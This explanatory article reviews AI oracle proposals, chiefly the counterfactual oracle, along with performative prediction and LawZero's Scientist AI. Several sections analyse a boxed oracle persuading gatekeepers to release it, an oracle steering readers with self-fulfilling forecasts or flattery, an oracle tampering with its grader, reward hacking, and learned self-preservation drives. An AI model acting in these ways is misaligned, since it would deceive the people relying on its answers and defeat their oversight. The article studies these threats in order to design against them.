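# Why AI oracle designs have not been built and deployed

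## What an AI oracle is and what deploying one would mean

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. The person who asks decides what to do next. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how capable AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, proposed oracles as a way to get knowledge from a very powerful machine without letting it do anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong.

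An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. For example, an oracle might report the cheapest flight to Lisbon, while an agent might compare flights, buy the ticket and move a meeting to fit.

For an oracle, how the system learns matters as much as what it may do. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants, is a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output, a person or program gives it a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can measure accuracy, sales, or how much a reader liked the answer, so the method does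 not necessarily reward truth. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, is trying to build something close to an oracle. Its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the most powerful current systems as trained to imitate human text and then rewarded for answers that users approve.

### Why researchers proposed systems that only answer

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), a long early treatment by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with that. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons for considering oracles. One is that physical confinement is practical, since a machine with no limbs or factory cannot build a means of escape, and engineers understand concrete bunkers and missing network cables fairly well.

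Another reason is that people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle should do. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and several religious groups each tried to build a "safe" autonomous AI, each would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ wildly. For a safe oracle, they would all specify that it must stay in the box and answer accurately. The paper supports this with a rough appeal to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Human values take a very long description and "answer accurately" a short one, so by this measure a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier than a safe autonomous AI.

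The paper advises against taking the comparison too literally, with good reason. The argument measures the length of the instruction, not how hard it is to make a machine follow it, and a short goal can be very hard to train into a system. "Accurately" is also less specific than it seems, since most questions have many accurate answers that would lead a reader in different directions.

Some researchers also hoped that an oracle might let people put off solving "value alignment", the problem of giving an AI goals compatible with human ones, and help them design safe autonomous systems in the meantime. Sarma and Hay (2017) report this view in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*.

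### Answers as a way of acting

The objection that shaped every later design is that, even if the box is perfect, "the AI can affect the world through its answers" (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). People read answers in order to act on them, and an oracle that influenced no one's actions would be useless.

Armstrong and O'Rourke express the worry in a very small model. A human has just asked the oracle a question, and the oracle can choose any output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ end the exchange with some ordinary reward. The output e is a message that eventually leads people to release the system, which brings the largest reward available. If R is the reward that follows each output, then R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every i, so a system that picks the output with the highest reward picks e, regardless of whether e is a true or helpful answer.

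The model's conclusions depend entirely on its assumptions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke chose to be pessimistic. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its goal is to escape, and that at least one message would get it released. They chose the worst case because nobody knows how capable such systems could become or how easily text can manipulate people, and a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones. The model is best read as a condition that a safe design must meet, and it doesn't estimate how likely a real system is to behave this way.

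The direct evidence about human gatekeepers came from a few informal games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in text conversations while another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for refusing to let him out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he talked his way out in three of five attempts. Five informal games for small stakes cannot establish how often gatekeepers would give in, but they do show that some people who have resolved to refuse, and who stand to gain by refusing, will give in to argument alone, even from another human.

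But an oracle can steer people without planning to escape. Suppose developers reward an oracle for correct forecasts and ask it which stock will rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that publishing the forecast can prompt investors to bid up the price, which makes the forecast come true. If several answers could do this, the reward favours the one readers will most reliably bring about, so the system is partly choosing the outcome it was supposed to describe. Rewarding an oracle for approval has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because its answers influence whether readers approve, and flattery wins approval easily. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that very weak manipulative oracles already existed in 2017 as news aggregators that deliver stories reinforcing what the user already believes.

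*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds two dangers. An oracle could supply a brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. An economy could also come to depend on an oracle, even an entirely honest one, so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. The paper sorts precautions into limits on what the oracle can do or say, checks that catch misbehaviour early, and control over the system's motivation. According to the paper, most of the gains from further research should come from work on motivation, because people probably already know how to confine an oracle and checks are too uncertain to rely on.

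### From boxing an oracle to training one

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the oracle among four "castes" of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's chapter summary, describes them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range, and a tool is not agent-like at all. Bostrom thought a genie more dangerous than an oracle, and that anyone planning to confine a genie might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But he also held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it seems. Even an oracle that works exactly as intended could be misused, because it does whatever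 its owner asks.

Bostrom left open whether an oracle would be a tool or a restricted agent, a question that people were already disputing before his book. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, Yudkowsky argued that even a system which only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. It has to plan which information to gather, work out what matters in it, and pick one answer out of an enormous space of possible responses, which takes a powerful process of optimization. The reading group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 16*, attributes a related view to Bostrom, that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools would share the troublesome features of agents. One participant objected that he or she was "pretty sure" no agent emerges when a modern constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions) runs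 its search.

Yudkowsky is surely right that good answers take optimization, but his argument does not establish what that optimization must target. A process can search very hard for an answer while ranking candidates only by how well they fit the evidence. It steers outcomes when it also ranks answers by what will happen after somebody reads them. The whole proposal depends on whether training can reliably produce a highly capable system that ranks answers by the evidence alone.

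For years there was little work on the question. Sarma and Hay knew of very little that put the analysis of superintelligent oracles in terms of actual machine learning. One exception was Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, which offered two designs. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance.

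The largest effort since then belongs to LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine piece from November 2026, puts the funding at $40 million. LawZero's project is Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that estimates how probable statements are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a question-answering system whose only "actions" are computing probabilistic answers.

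Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later made a formal safety argument for its central component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Their own aim is to train the system so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Their argument relies on the distinction between predicting agents and being an agent. An honest predictor can forecast how a liar will behave, and even the effects of its own published answers, without choosing those answers for their effects. They call such a system disinterested.

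The two Scientist AI papers differ somewhat on ordinary language models, and the difference matters for judging how far existing systems are from an oracle. The 2025 proposal classes a language model that has only learned to predict text as not goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues are more worried in 2026. They say that a model that learns to imitate human writing may plausibly pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning on human approval then makes matters worse. On the later view, leaving out the reinforcement learning would not be enough to turn a language model into a disinterested oracle.

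### Four tests for a deployed oracle

Plenty of existing software answers questions, so a claim that nobody has deployed an oracle needs a definite standard. A deployed oracle, in the sense that matters for the safety argument, passes four tests:

1. The system only answers questions.
2. Its training gives it no incentive to steer events through its answers.
3. Its ability is general and near that of the best current models.
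4. People outside the laboratory that built it can use it.

A product is an oracle only if the whole product, not just the model inside it, is restricted to answering questions. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using their predictor as part of an agentic system. If a company feeds an oracle's answers directly into software that acts on them, its customers are using an agent.

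The test about incentives concerns how developers trained the system, so good behavior alone cannot show whether it passes. A system could give honest answers for years because honesty happened to earn approval on the questions people asked. A system with no incentive to steer can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their definition of honesty, under which a predictor may err because it has too little data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power. An outsider who wants to know whether a product passes therefore needs to see the training procedure rather than rely on a record of its answers.

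If an oracle did not need general ability, oracles would be common. Bostrom counted the pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle. Sarma and Hay similarly described computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals symbolically, as primitive domain-specific oracles. They saw less promise in a rigorous analysis of the question-answering products of their day, such as IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha, as a class, because these were built so differently from one another.

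The standard also rises each time a stronger model appears. This affects LawZero because it intends its system to monitor other AI systems, and Bengio told reporters at the launch that a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He said the early work was meant to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories would then pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

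A system counts as deployed, rather than as research, only if the public can use it. This excludes laboratories' internal tools and the one experiment that Armstrong and O'Rourke ran, in which a small neural network predicted the profits of fictional companies. It also excludes Scientist AI, which had not reached the public by late 2026. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them first as a guardrail that blocks other systems' actions when the predicted harm is too high. Chat assistants are general and open to the public, but their developers train them partly on human approval.

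A search of public sources found no system that passes all four tests, but this does not prove that none exists. A secret oracle inside a company or government would not count, because it would fail the test of public access. The search is more likely to have missed a product that nobody calls an oracle, whose developer avoided rewarding it for the effects of its answers but never published the details of its training.

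## The counterfactual oracle: rewarding only answers nobody reads

In machine learning, a performative prediction is a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts, like the stock tip that raises a share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle so that it would get no reward for this kind of influence.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the published probability of a run, the actual probability in their example is

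f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast that is still correct after people have read it is called a fixed point, because the formula returns the same number that went in. This formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could truthfully publish any of them, although depositors would much prefer 10%. Any other forecast would be inaccurate once published. If the newspaper announces 80%, the actual probability becomes 82%, and if it announces 30%, the actual probability becomes 25%.

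Some questions have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In this simplified model, distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise always occur. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so any probability the forecaster publishes is wrong.

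### How accuracy scores come to reward influence

To get honest forecasts, people normally use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring predictions under which stating one's true expectation gives the best expected score. Squared error is the standard example. Let F be the quantity in question, say a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's output. The score is −(F − o)², which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Its expected value splits into two parts:

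E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

Here E(F) is the expected value of F, and Var(F) is its variance, a measure of how widely F scatters around that value. If the forecast cannot affect F, the variance lowers the score by a fixed amount. The oracle can only improve its score by shrinking the other term, and it does best by answering o = E(F), its honest expectation.

Once people read the forecast, Var(F) and E(F) both depend on o. The oracle can then gain by choosing an output that makes F less variable, which makes the world easier to predict. In the bank example, let F be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain causes one with probability 94.6%, and the expected error is then 0.054, lower than any other forecast can achieve. So the best-scoring forecast is false, and it also makes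 a run more likely than any other forecast would.

The bank example reflects a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have only one honest forecast, yet a dishonest forecast scores better. They also prove that if the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts at the extremes of certainty.

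### Hiding the answer from everyone except the grader

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to score the oracle only on answers that had no readers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that a machine will later be able to measure.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o, which nobody may see yet.
3. A random draw, which the oracle cannot predict, decides whether to erase the answer. The probability of erasure is small.
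4. If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read what it wrote.
5. If the draw calls for erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The case in step 5 is an erasure event, written E. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

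where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. (The letter E in front of a bracket still means an expected value.) Since the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, only the erased cases contribute to its expected value. With squared error this gives

E(R) = −P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

in which P(E) is the probability of erasure and the bar means "given that". Nobody reads o in an erasure event, so neither Var(F | E) nor E(F | E) can depend on it. The variance is a fixed cost again, and the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected outcome if the answer is never read. The probability P(E) multiplies everything, so it has no effect on which answer is best, though it does affect how quickly the oracle collects the scored answers it learns from.

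The same reasoning applies to a message that persuades people to release the system. The message works only if somebody reads it, and the oracle gets no reward when that happens. The design also gives a sensible answer to the Covid question that had no correct forecast. If officials would not order distancing without a forecast, the oracle predicts many cases, and officials who read the prediction can prevent them.

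Without erasure, a scoring rule that looks harmless can reward manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of proper scoring rules, one of which gives the score 2oF − o². It differs from squared error only by the term F², and they treat the two as equivalent because the oracle has no influence over F². That is true when nobody reads the answer. If the oracle were scored on published answers, the two rules would behave very differently, because 2oF − o² gives a higher score when F is larger. The oracle could then increase its score by forecasting a high share price and thereby raising that price.

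The argument also needs an automatic grader that the oracle cannot corrupt and a random draw that it cannot influence. With squared error, an erased answer scores zero at best and a published answer always scores zero. An oracle with some control over the draw would therefore do best by avoiding erasure, and then it would have no incentive to answer accurately.

### The experiment with 26 fictional companies

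Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem in their 2017–18 paper. They invented 26 companies and trained an oracle to predict each one's profit. If nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of the undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast.

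The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was the company in question, one of 26, and its output was a profit figure. It learned only from erased episodes.

For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast. If the forecast is published, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, the one that publication would make true, is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A forecaster that kept learning from published results would get there in steps. A forecast of 6 would produce a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 would produce 8.88, and so on up to 10.5. Its forecasts would then be accurate, but they would have raised the profit by 75%.

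In the experiment, the mean squared error on erased episodes fell to zero. The error on published episodes did not, because the oracle was predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. The formula implies that the error on published episodes should settle near 19 if the questions are spread evenly over the companies, or a typical miss of about 4.4 on profits between 0 and 25. A reader who knew exactly how investors respond could correct for the difference, but nobody knows that in real markets.

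The experiment confirms that the reward trains a network towards E(F | E), and it shows how much this reduces accuracy when people do read the answers. It provides little evidence about safety, because the network had no information about investors, no choice of wording and no output that could get it released. On erased episodes its task was to learn a fixed list of 26 numbers, which almost any learning method can do. A network this small could not have influenced its readers on purpose under any reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a capable system trained in this way would refrain from influencing them.

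### Versions of the design

After the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward or utility function, Armstrong showed in 2019 that it can work without one. In this version the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a marker to the record. The oracle always predicts what would come next if its current prediction were about to be erased. In that case, as long as no information leaks out, the next observation has the same probabilities whatever the oracle predicts, so there is no loop to solve.

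This version also lets operators estimate how much publication could change the outcome. They can run the predictor once assuming its answer will be erased and once without that assumption, then compare the results. For the company above, the results would be 6 and 10.5. However, the run without the assumption produces the kind of self-confirming forecast that the design exists to avoid, so operators would have to keep it from readers.

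*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) translates the design into ordinary machine-learning terms. Supervised learning trains a system on questions paired with correct answers (labels), and online learning means training continues while the system is in use. On this reading, an erasure event is a case randomly selected for training. The oracle's output must stay sealed until the label exists, so that it can't influence the label. People may look at the question in the meantime, but not at the oracle's answer.

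Besides keeping answers secret, the randomness should make good behaviour in training carry over to use, an idea Wei Dai takes from Christiano's earlier note on the website Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually train a system on one set of cases and then use it on others, where it may behave differently. If the draw happens after the system has answered, and the system cannot predict it, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the cases in which people rely on the answer. The translation makes the design look much less exotic, since the design consists of familiar techniques plus a rule about who may see the output and when.

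In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed a version that shows people every answer. His oracle builds a model of the world from experience, then edits the model so that people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. It picks the answer that best predicts events in this edited world and displays it in the real one. Holtman wants to use such a system to predict future dangers, so that readers can act on the predictions and keep them from coming true.

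This avoids erasing useful answers, but, as Holtman recognises, the oracle then has to learn to predict what happens when the screen is blank from records that contain no such cases. He suggests using records of occasions when people received the answer to some unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. That seems reasonable for isolated questions, but less so for a heavily used oracle whose answers on one subject affect many others. Holtman's version also lacks a check that Armstrong and O'Rourke get by really erasing some answers, which lets them compare the oracle's predictions with what happens when nobody reads them. Holtman's oracle has to extrapolate to that case, and nobody would find out if it did so badly.

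### Other remedies for performative prediction

Changing the scoring rule helps only in narrow cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation on yes-or-no questions, in a model that also includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues also found rules for two-outcome questions that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But any rule that achieves this has extremely uneven stakes. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honest, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

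Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes to see how large the errors might be, scoring the forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecast differed from the actual probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. This figure is only a first indication, because outcomes in these toy worlds respond linearly to forecasts.

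They see more promise in changing how the forecaster learns. A developer can repeatedly fit the forecast to the outcomes the previous forecast produced, treating those outcomes as given, as with the company forecast that climbs from 6 to 10.5. Under suitable conditions, such procedures settle on a fixed point, so the forecasts become honest. The starting point, not the score, determines which fixed point they reach. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts to 90%. Depositors might then receive an accurate forecast of a run that the forecast itself had caused.

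Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. The Covid forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both statements remain true after officials read them. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast always exists if the conditions account for every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome. They also prove that the usual scoring rules can fail to reward that forecast, and they propose two solutions. One is a set of rules for settings where the forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision. The other is to base scores on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the outcomes it produced.

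Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains how conditional forecasts bring manipulation back. Suppose a decision-maker wants a good outcome, which action A produces half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and the forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If it is honest about B but claims that A succeeds only a fifth of the time, the decision-maker chooses B and the forecaster expects −0.56. The false forecast about A is never scored because nobody tries A.

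Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, because its rivals' accuracy improves just as much. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between conflicting forecasts, the decision-maker picks the best action in every equilibrium (a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report). In a toy environment, training on this score prevented manipulation and could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for difficult questions.

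A counterfactual oracle's answer is also a conditional forecast, and its only condition is that nobody reads it. In theory, a decision-maker can get honest forecasts about every action by sometimes choosing actions at random, but Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action now and then. Hiding an answer at random is much easier, which helps explain why the counterfactual oracle's forecasts are so easy to score. However, the answer describes a world in which nobody has seen the forecast, so the reader has to work out what publishing it will change.

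### Would a trained network pursue this reward?

The mathematics shows which answer earns the most reward, but not that a trained network will look for that answer or do so for the right reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that maximises its reward within a single episode, and conclude that their designs are "both safe and useful". Wei Dai called this conclusion wrong or misleading because several problems remain. The most discussed was inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained system pursues the objective its developers used in training.

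In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so an oracle searching for ways to reduce its error might find a way to tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error, does not optimise for tampering, so a network that tampered anyway would be a failure of inner alignment. Wei Dai then pointed out that this failure would be hard to detect, because a network that tries to be accurate behaves the same as one that tries to get a low error score from the grader until a chance to tamper appears. Even a network that tries to be accurate could influence the outcome to match its answer. Developers need a network that treats the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't, and Wei Dai thought this "a rather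 unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, turn this worry into a general argument. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing what to predict. If developers train an oracle on historical data, none of the events in the data depended on its predictions. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore fit the data equally well, and training could produce either.

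Asking an oracle to predict a counterfactual world does not necessarily stop it from trying to influence the real one either. Rubi and Johannes compare it to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose the answer that will impress their real friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, while choosing its words for their effect on the people who do.

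Random erasure partly solves this problem, and does so better than training on history. The oracle can't tell in advance which answers will be erased. If it regularly slants its answers to influence readers, some of the slanted answers will be erased and graded, they will score badly, and training will remove the habit. But erasure gives less protection against a single manipulative message. If operators erase one answer in a hundred, such a message reaches its readers 99 times out of 100, and training can correct it only in the remaining case. The score also can't penalise a choice between two equally accurate answers. There is little room for such choices when the answer is a single number, but a lot when it is a page of text.

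A related dispute is whether an oracle would care about later questions. If it did, it might give a poor answer now to get easier questions later. The safety argument therefore needs a myopic oracle, meaning one that considers only the current episode. One participant in the discussion, Ofer, described a training method that could produce a non-myopic one. It scrambles the whole network after every failure and leaves it alone after every success, so the networks that survive longest are those that arrange to succeed in all future episodes. Ofer later accepted that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, although it may still apply to evolutionary methods. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly.

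Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, was less reassured. He argued that systems that plan across episodes might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if the training method never rewards long-term planning. Rubi and Johannes think that myopia is probably the default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. They make a similar argument for honesty, on the grounds that reporting one's estimated probabilities takes less computation than working out which report would score best, and the extra work brings no benefit in training. This argument would be a weak foundation for a deployed system, because it relies on training happening to prefer the simpler procedure.

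Wei Dai raised another problem, which comes from the delay before scoring. An erased answer about a share price in three months can't be scored until the three months have passed. If the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI system will control the automatic grader by then, it can expect the most reward by giving whatever answer that controller will reward. The grader therefore has to stay secure until the last erased answer has been scored.

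### Several oracles answering the same question

Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed that erasure can fail if people ask again. Suppose an erasure event hides the first oracle's answer, and the user puts the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's best answer now describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would comply, because operators will want to know the answer. They also think operators can easily rephrase a question or split it into parts without noticing that they are repeating it.

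Rival companies make the problem harder. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's. Suppose the two oracles forecast profit for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, and investors respond to the one forecast they can read as strongly as they did to the single forecast in the experiment. If the second oracle forecasts b, the first oracle's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6b, and the same holds in reverse. Both conditions are met only when each oracle forecasts 10.5, which is the self-confirming forecast that the counterfactual rule was meant to prevent, even though both oracles follow the rule exactly.

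Neither oracle chose 10.5 to achieve anything, so this is less worrying than deliberate manipulation. It could still do damage in a case like the bank run, where one of the self-confirming forecasts is of a disaster.

One possible solution is to have the oracle predict a world in which oracles do not exist and nobody can build one. Rubi and Johannes point out that questions about such a world never get resolved, so there is nothing to train on, and that the oracle's answers might be of little use in a world full of AI systems. A commenter on their post proposed a milder assumption, that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. This is closer to the real world, but it has the same training problem unless all the oracles actually go unread at the same time.

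Developers could arrange that with a shared random draw that erases every oracle's answer to a question at once. If each oracle instead lost one answer in a hundred independently, two oracles would both lose their answers to the same question only once in ten thousand questions, and three would do so only once in a million. A shared draw would keep the rate at one in a hundred, but competing companies would have to agree on which questions count as the same, and all of them would have to go without an answer whenever the draw erased it.

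## Where a counterfactual oracle's training feedback would come from

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, so it gets no feedback on most of the questions it answers. The number of scores it receives is the number of questions multiplied by the erasure rate, which is the fraction of answers withheld from readers. Each score arrives only when the outcome is known.

### How long the scores take to arrive

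Suppose users ask 1,000 questions a day, the operators erase 1% of the answers, and each outcome takes 90 days to become known. After the first 90 days, the oracle receives 10 scores a day. Collecting 100,000 scores then takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Questions a day | Share erased | Wait for the outcome | Scores a day | Time to 100,000 scores |
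|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 90 days | 10 | 27.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7 days | 10 | 27.4 years |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90 days | 100 | 3.0 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90 days | 1,000 | 190 days |
| 100,000 | 1% | 7 days | 1,000 | 107 days |

Question volume has the largest effect on how long training takes. A shorter wait for feedback hardly speeds up the training of a little-used oracle, because the waits overlap and together add only one waiting period to the total time. But it does reduce the number of questions that must go unanswered, because operators may not put an erased question to a second oracle during the wait. With 10 erasures a day, about 900 questions are off limits to oracles at any time if the wait is 90 days, and about 70 if it is seven days.

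Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow one erasure event to cover a batch of questions, with the answers' scores added together as the reward. If each of the 1,000 daily users sends 100 questions instead of one, the oracle gets 1,000 scores a day on average. Batching helps only because it brings in more questions, and the oracle learns less from 100 questions about one election than from 100 unrelated ones.

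Operators could write extra questions purely for training and erase every answer to them. No user would go without an answer, but the oracle might learn to tell these questions from real ones. Choosing at random which answers to erase is supposed to prevent that.

The figure of 100,000 is an illustration, since the number of scores needed depends on what training has to correct. A regular bias would show up within weeks. But if one answer in 10,000 contained a manipulative message, at the original rates such a message would appear among the erased answers about once in 1,000 days, and by then readers would have received about 99 others.

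### Which questions a machine can score

The scorer has to judge a hidden answer without help from anyone who has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions that people can specify fully in advance. The scorer can check a predicted share price with only a data feed and a formula. To score a written answer, it needs a way to judge text, usually another language model, and the oracle could learn to write answers that score well rather than answers that are true.

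Work on forecasting models shows that scoring quickly becomes difficult. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to give short answers, usually a name or a place, and used a small language model to judge whether each one matched the real outcome. Their manual checks found this grading correct at least 95% of the time. They left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that early attempts using only reinforcement learning consistently led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. The developers responded by training the model on examples of sound reasoning before applying reinforcement learning.

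Some outcomes, such as election results, become known whether or not anyone forecasts them, but others exist only if somebody produces them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. If the draw erases the answer, the operators still have to run the trial and give the result to the scorer. If they test treatments only after reading an encouraging answer, the erased answers are never scored and the oracle has no incentive to be right about treatments.

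The questions that remain are mostly about measurable events that will happen soon and be recorded anyway. Each answer describes what would happen if nobody acted on it, which makes it useful as a warning. For example, a forecast that a river will flood a town tells people what to prevent. But at a 1% erasure rate, operators have to withhold one warning in a hundred.

Planning is a much worse fit for a counterfactual oracle. Planners choosing between two sites for a hospital want to know how each would perform. The oracle can predict which site they would pick without its help and how that site would perform, but it learns nothing about the rejected site unless planners sometimes build there.

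### What people proposed in the 2019 contest

*Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 announcement offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, includes an example where the feedback comes from a trial. Funders want to choose among a million AI safety projects, and they ask the oracle which team would beat the others most consistently. They commit that, if the answer is erased before they see it, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. This is possible in principle, but each erasure means paying for two teams and waiting a year. If the oracle can be scored only when the team it named is one of the two, it will almost never be scored with a million candidates.

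After reading some of the entries, Armstrong added a rule that entrants must say how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome. Many entries failed to do this. One participant wanted to ask "What is good?", and another replied that the scorer would already need a definition of good.

The entries that avoided the long wait asked for answers that a computer could check at once. Participants suggested asking for mathematical proofs, which a proof-checking program can verify, and for game-playing programs, which can play against an opponent. Another entry used five-year-old records of how 100 mice with cancer were treated and how long they survived. The oracle would write a program to predict how long each mouse lived, and shorter programs would score higher, to keep the oracle from submitting a copy of itself.

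Other entries relied on public records and asked the oracle to predict crimes, newspaper articles, or the answers to open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. One entrant, who had taken part in a human forecasting tournament, warned that a precise question can miss what people want to know. One question in the tournament concerned two countries that signed a peace treaty, which collapsed two days later. Forecasters who had expected no lasting peace lost points, although they had understood the situation well.

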